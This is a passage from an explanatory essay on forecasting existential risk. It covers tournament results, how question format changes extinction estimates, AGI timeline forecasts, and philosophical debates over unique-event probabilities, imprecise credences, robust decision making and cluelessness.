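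Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This might mean they understood both sides better. But people with common opinions may also find it easier to guess what others think, and being good at predicting opinions doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting disasters.

Some participants blamed the format. They communicated mostly through written comments, with team members they knew only by username. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. He also said one initial forecast about pandemics had taken him around 90 minutes. Another had wanted to arrange calls to examine the disagreements properly. Richer discussion might have led people to change their forecasts more, although those who had already made up their minds might have resisted that too.

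### How the question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up, the institute showed members of the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds of the form "1 in so many". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

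Someone who thinks a risk is small but not zero may write 1% on a percentage scale because it looks like the lowest option. The same person, reminded of how rarely lightning kills anyone, may give odds of one in several million. Because the institute changed both the examples and the answer format, we can't tell which mattered more. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about this and proposed experiments to separate the two effects.

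Most respondents had probably never formed a precise belief about the risk of human extinction, so neither figure is obviously the public's real opinion. But the choice of format could reverse a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%, an estimate of 5% is 25 times the threshold, while 1 in 15 million is 30,000 times too low.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less vulnerable to the change of format, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that being less vulnerable might not be enough. If the change lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of only 10,000, their 6% would become 6 in a million. Nobody in the discussion had tested the effect on either group. The effect is a particular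 problem for expected-value arguments that depend on risks of one in a million or less, because people have little practice in telling such small numbers apart.

### Scoring the tournament after three years

The tournament also included questions that would resolve much sooner. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how the forecasters did.

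Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The first three rows below show the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last row concerns AI reaching gold-medal level by July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
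|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on each of these. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which explains all four outcomes, so they aren't independent. The evidence therefore probably favours the experts by somewhere between two and four to one, the range of the individual ratios. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

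Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI is therefore not strong evidence that they understood technological change better in general.

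Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but the typical individual did worse than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

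The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction every time until extinction happened. So success on such questions is little evidence of who can recognise a rare danger in advance.

The institute found that participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. So far, then, we can't settle disagreements about the long run by adopting the views of the most accurate participants. With at most 169 people, a correlation would have to be larger than about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, so a weak relationship could still exist, but it would not help much in choosing between 1% and 6%.

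Later results may not help much either. Participants who were worried about AI and those who were not gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions. If two people both give an event a 30% chance, we learn nothing about which of them to trust when it happens. To compare the two groups, we need short-term questions on which they disagree, and the tournament seems to contain few of them.

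The scores can measure calibration, or how well people's probabilities match what happens, over a few years. They don't test the doomsday argument, the simulation argument or the Great Filter. Someone could be right about self-sampling and bad at forecasting the price of hydrogen, and none of the three arguments makes any particular price or test score more likely. Finding independent life on Mars would directly change the odds in Hanson's Great Filter argument, however accurate his other forecasts had been.

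### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Forecasts about AI seem to be more accurate when the deadline is close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at predictions made about a year ahead. The median forecast was about right on two difficult benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some respondents judged that test by how hard it looked rather than by extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to be more reluctant to publish high scores.

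Forecasts of when AGI will arrive look further ahead, and they depend heavily on how the question defines the goal. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second requires people to put the machines to work as well as build them, but it is not obvious why that should take 69 years. Asking about the same definition in a different way can shift the median by 10 to 15 years. Estimates also change between surveys, and the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey conducted only a year before. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts to collect their predictions about AI progress over time.

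Bostrom's 1997 forecast has about eleven years left. It looks optimistic beside the survey's median of 2047, particularly because superintelligence means far exceeding the best humans, not just outperforming them. It looks more reasonable beside the prediction markets and models based on computing power that Sarma and colleagues describe, whose central estimates for AGI fall in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, superintelligence by 2037 would be quite plausible, but they have commercial reasons to sound confident.

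One question in the tournament is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he doesn't. In Watson's interview *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années»*, Bostrom said that we already have systems close to human level, but he did not call them AGI. The answer will depend partly on how he chooses to use the term.

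## Whether probabilities without frequencies mean anything

Nobody can check a 1% or a 6% chance of human extinction against past frequencies, because humanity has never gone extinct. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished **risk**, where people know the probabilities or can measure them, from **uncertainty**, where they can't. A company that insures thousands of houses against fire faces risk. Anyone asking whether a future technology will destroy civilisation seems to face uncertainty, even if they give their answer as a percentage.

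### The case against using the numbers for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply this kind of objection to extinction caused by AI. They see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: counting similar past events, deducing it from a model that both sides trust, or pointing to a good forecasting record. They argue that all three fail here.

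To estimate a probability from past events, we need a reference class, which is the group of similar cases we count. Car insurers can use the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change their estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

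A model can substitute for a record of how often something has happened, as it does with asteroid impacts. No human has seen an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to larger sizes. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

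The remaining basis for trusting a probability is the forecaster's record, but being good at predicting elections gives someone no special authority on whether aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores can't be used to identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, we would need about 100 million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule.

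But they give the two forecasters different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same thousand or so questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, the better one would score higher about 95% of the time under the logarithmic rule. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than they suggest. The lack of similar cases is the stronger objection, because the questions would have to be about more ordinary rare events, and we would learn little about AI from a good score on those.

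They also suspect that scoring rules raise estimates. Suppose you are 90% sure that a risk is 0.01% but think there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 1%, a hundred times the value you think most likely, and the usual rules reward you for reporting the average. An expected-value calculation requires that average, even though it may look inflated.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom because of estimates that reasonable people can reject. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Hickman, who then worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that such probabilities can be useful for policy.

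Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible would, taken literally, rule out fire insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about probability with no frequencies behind it. One reader of their essay argued that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that good policies should help in that case too.

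### A number that expresses ignorance

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, has given several estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Hinton told the writer Sebastian Mallaby it was 50%, "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number", according to Garton Ash's *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)* (2026). In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not unreasonable, though nobody knew how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said assuming a figure as low as 1% would be very foolish.

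A month later he defended a range of 10–20% over the next few decades, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that the figure was not based on science or research. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answered that he wasn't making a prediction. He wanted people to understand that something extremely serious might really happen, and he compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into.

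Hinton gives extinction a 50% chance because he sees no way to choose between extinction and survival. But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Treating Bostrom's four families of futures as equally likely would give extinction 25%. And someone who says 50% out of ignorance about extinction by 2100 would presumably say the same about extinction by 2200, which together imply that there is no chance of extinction between those dates.

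A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A coin that has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed may both get a 50% chance of heads. If each then lands heads once, Laplace's rule raises the chance to 50.5% for the first coin and 67% for the second. Hinton's 50% is like the second coin's, so a little evidence should change it a lot, but a listener who hears only the number can't know that.

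Numbers don't reliably convey seriousness either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would reserve that word for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

### The Bayesian reply

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti connected degrees of belief to betting, an approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). If your credence in rain tomorrow is 30%, you regard 30p as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Suppose you would pay 60p for that ticket and 60p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell you both, and you will lose 20p whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. You can avoid one only if your credences obey the rules of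 probability, a requirement known as coherence. The argument doesn't require tomorrow to be one of a long series of similar days, so it also applies to unique events.

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but people still have to decide how to act on the risk. A government that refuses to spend £1 billion to remove a risk of losing £1 trillion is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 0.1%, even if it declines to give one.

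This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep probabilities out of the decision, but it doesn't show that the government has a precise credence. Its refusal is as consistent with a risk of 0.09% as with one of 0.00001%. The betting argument also assumes that you would buy or sell at the same price. But you might buy the rain ticket only at 20p or less and sell it only at 60p or more. If you priced the dry-weather ticket to match, nobody could use these prices to guarantee you a loss. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, whose doctoral thesis criticises Dutch book arguments, prefers a model of belief that allows gaps like this.

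Coherence also doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities. Two people can both be coherent if one starts by giving a disaster a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in ten, even if they agree about how strongly new evidence supports it.

| Likelihood ratio in favour of the disaster | Starting at one in a million | Starting at one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 53% |
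| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 million | 50% | 99.999% |
| 10 million | 91% | 99.9999% |

Two people with very different priors can see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of ten, and still disagree about whether a disaster will happen, one thinking it more likely than not and the other thinking it almost impossible. Seven independent findings of that strength could bring them both above 90%. In subjects with plenty of data, people who start far apart often end up close together, but there are few such findings about human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suspect that forecasts about AI mostly reflect the priors people had when they joined the debate.

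### Using a set of probabilities

Hinton's remarks to the BBC are more informative than his 50%. He rejects 1% and accepts 10%, without claiming to know the exact figure. Supporters of **imprecise probability** would represent a view like this with a set of credences, like a committee whose members each have precise credences and update them in the usual way. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that declining to choose one number can reflect a clear judgement that the evidence doesn't justify any particular choice, rather than muddled thinking.

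Precise beliefs can also lead to a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If two steps towards a disaster each have a 60% chance and you have no idea how they are related, the chance of both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Some decisions don't require a narrower range of probabilities. Suppose the members of a committee assign probabilities from 0.5% to 20% to a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. A precaution that costs 3 units and removes the risk is worth taking at any of these probabilities, because even at 0.5% it prevents an expected loss of 5 units. If the precaution cost 50 units instead, it would be worth taking only at probabilities above 5%, so the members would disagree about it.

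A set of credences can also explain a common pattern of choices. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were maximising expected value, they would have to think blue less likely than red to make the first choice and more likely to make the second, so no single probability for blue fits both. But if they allow that probability to be anything from zero to two-thirds, we can understand both choices as a preference for bets with known odds.

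The approach has some strange consequences. Suppose a friend knows whether a claim is true, but you know nothing about it, so your credences in it run from 0 to 100%. She covers the two sides of a fair coin with stickers that read "true" and "false", putting the correct answer on heads. Before she tosses it, you are exactly 50% confident of heads. It lands with "true" facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credences in heads now also run from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if "false" had come up, so you knew in advance that looking at the coin would leave you with no idea how it had landed.

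This widening is called dilation. Defenders reply that each member of the committee has reasoned correctly, because anyone who was already confident that the claim was true should now be confident of heads, and the members disagreed about the claim from the start. But with precise credences, free information never makes decisions worse on average, and dilation suggests that this may not hold for sets of credences.

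You also still have to choose which priors to include in the set. If it includes every credence from 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence can never narrow it. If it runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes the range to 1 in 100,000 to 53%. To learn much from limited evidence, you have to leave out the more extreme priors, and you need a reason to do so.

The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences can lead to bad sequences of decisions. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin that might be biased to any degree. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Depending on the bias, the expected value of each bet could be anywhere from minus £10 to plus £15, so you may feel free to refuse each in turn. Yet accepting both would guarantee you £5. Some decision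 rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both, though they have odd results in other cases. A government that judges precautions one at a time could make the same mistake, rejecting two that would be certain to help if adopted together.

### Choosing policies for many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed another way to act without agreed probabilities at the RAND Corporation, which they described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In **robust decision making**, analysts start with several possible policies, rather than agreeing on a forecast and then looking for the best policy. They use computer models to see how each policy performs in a large number of futures and to find the conditions in which it fails. They can then improve the policy, often by adding steps to take only if certain warning signs appear, and test it again.

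One way to compare the results is by regret, which is the loss under a policy minus the smallest loss any available policy would have produced in the same future. The losses below are invented.

| Policy towards a new technology | Slight danger | Moderate danger | Severe but gradual danger | Severe and sudden danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Watch closely and restrict if needed | 10 | 15 | 70 | 1,000 |
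| Ban | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If we leave out the sudden danger, close watching looks robust, because its greatest regret is 20, compared with 50 for a ban and 150 for no precautions. If we include the sudden danger, the greatest regret from close watching rises to 950 and the ban looks best. Analysts who leave that future out because it is too far-fetched are making a judgement about its probability. If the other three futures are equally likely, close watching has a lower expected loss than the ban only if the chance of the sudden danger is below about 1.9%. Counting how many futures a policy does well in doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives every future on the list equal weight.

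The method is still useful for finding break-even thresholds like this one. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI, comparing it to defence planning, in which officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise planners to focus on scenarios that are "plausible" as well as consequential, and deciding what is plausible again requires a rough probability.

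They also point out that officials who are given a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why the effect of an action is especially hard to estimate for AI. With an asteroid, we can compare the risk if nobody does anything with the risk if we try to deflect it. But companies make AI systems more controllable as part of making a useful product, so it is hard to say what doing nothing about safety would mean.

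### When even the direction is unclear

An action may also have such complicated effects that we can't tell whether it does more good than harm. Greaves begins *Cluelessness* with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, which can change which children they conceive, and those children will affect the world for thousands of years. Such effects don't fade or reliably cancel out. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, their combined size tends to grow with the square root of their number, so 10,000 equal effects would typically add up to about 100 times the size of one. We therefore have almost no idea whether helping her will turn out for the best.

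Greaves argues that this shouldn't affect the decision. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past her, in exactly parallel ways. We should give the two stories equal credence, so they make no difference to the expected values. The philosopher James Lenman objects that treating possibilities equally leads to contradictions, as it did with Hinton's 50%. Greaves replies that this only shows that we can't treat possibilities equally in every case. Equal credences still seem right when two stories are exact mirror images.

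Greaves finds other cases much harder. Charity evaluators recommend paying for bednets because the nets prevent young children from dying of malaria. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where the considerations are not symmetrical and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

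One response is to adopt the credences that seem best and choose the option with the higher expected value. Greaves allows that this may be right, but it doesn't explain why people find such choices so uncomfortable. She therefore explores imprecise credences, with some committee members favouring the bednets and others opposing them. If an action is permissible whenever no alternative is better according to every member, we may pick either option, as we would between two identical haystacks, and have no reason to worry. If an action is permissible only when no member prefers an alternative, neither option is allowed. Greaves thinks the most promising view is that there is no definite fact about which option is permissible. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, doubts that imprecise credences explain the problem well, partly because philosophers disagree so much about how to choose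 with them.

A participant in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online discussion of a paper on the same subject, argues that credences should always be precise and that similar reasoning would make us clueless about our own interests. Greaves herself raises a related doubt, which is that most people manage to make decisions about careers, children and war without feeling paralysed, even though nobody knows exactly how to weigh the competing reasons.

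Complex cluelessness is a particular problem for expected-value arguments about existential risk. When we know that a precaution reduces the risk, the stakes can be so high that the exact probabilities don't matter. But suppose some committee members think a treaty to slow AI development would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, while others think it would raise the risk by the same amount, perhaps by moving the work into secret projects. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth, the expected effect ranges from saving 10^13 lives to losing 10^13. Someone with precise credences who thought the treaty 60% likely to help and 40% likely to harm would calculate an expected gain of two trillion lives, and someone who reversed those percentages would calculate an equally large loss.
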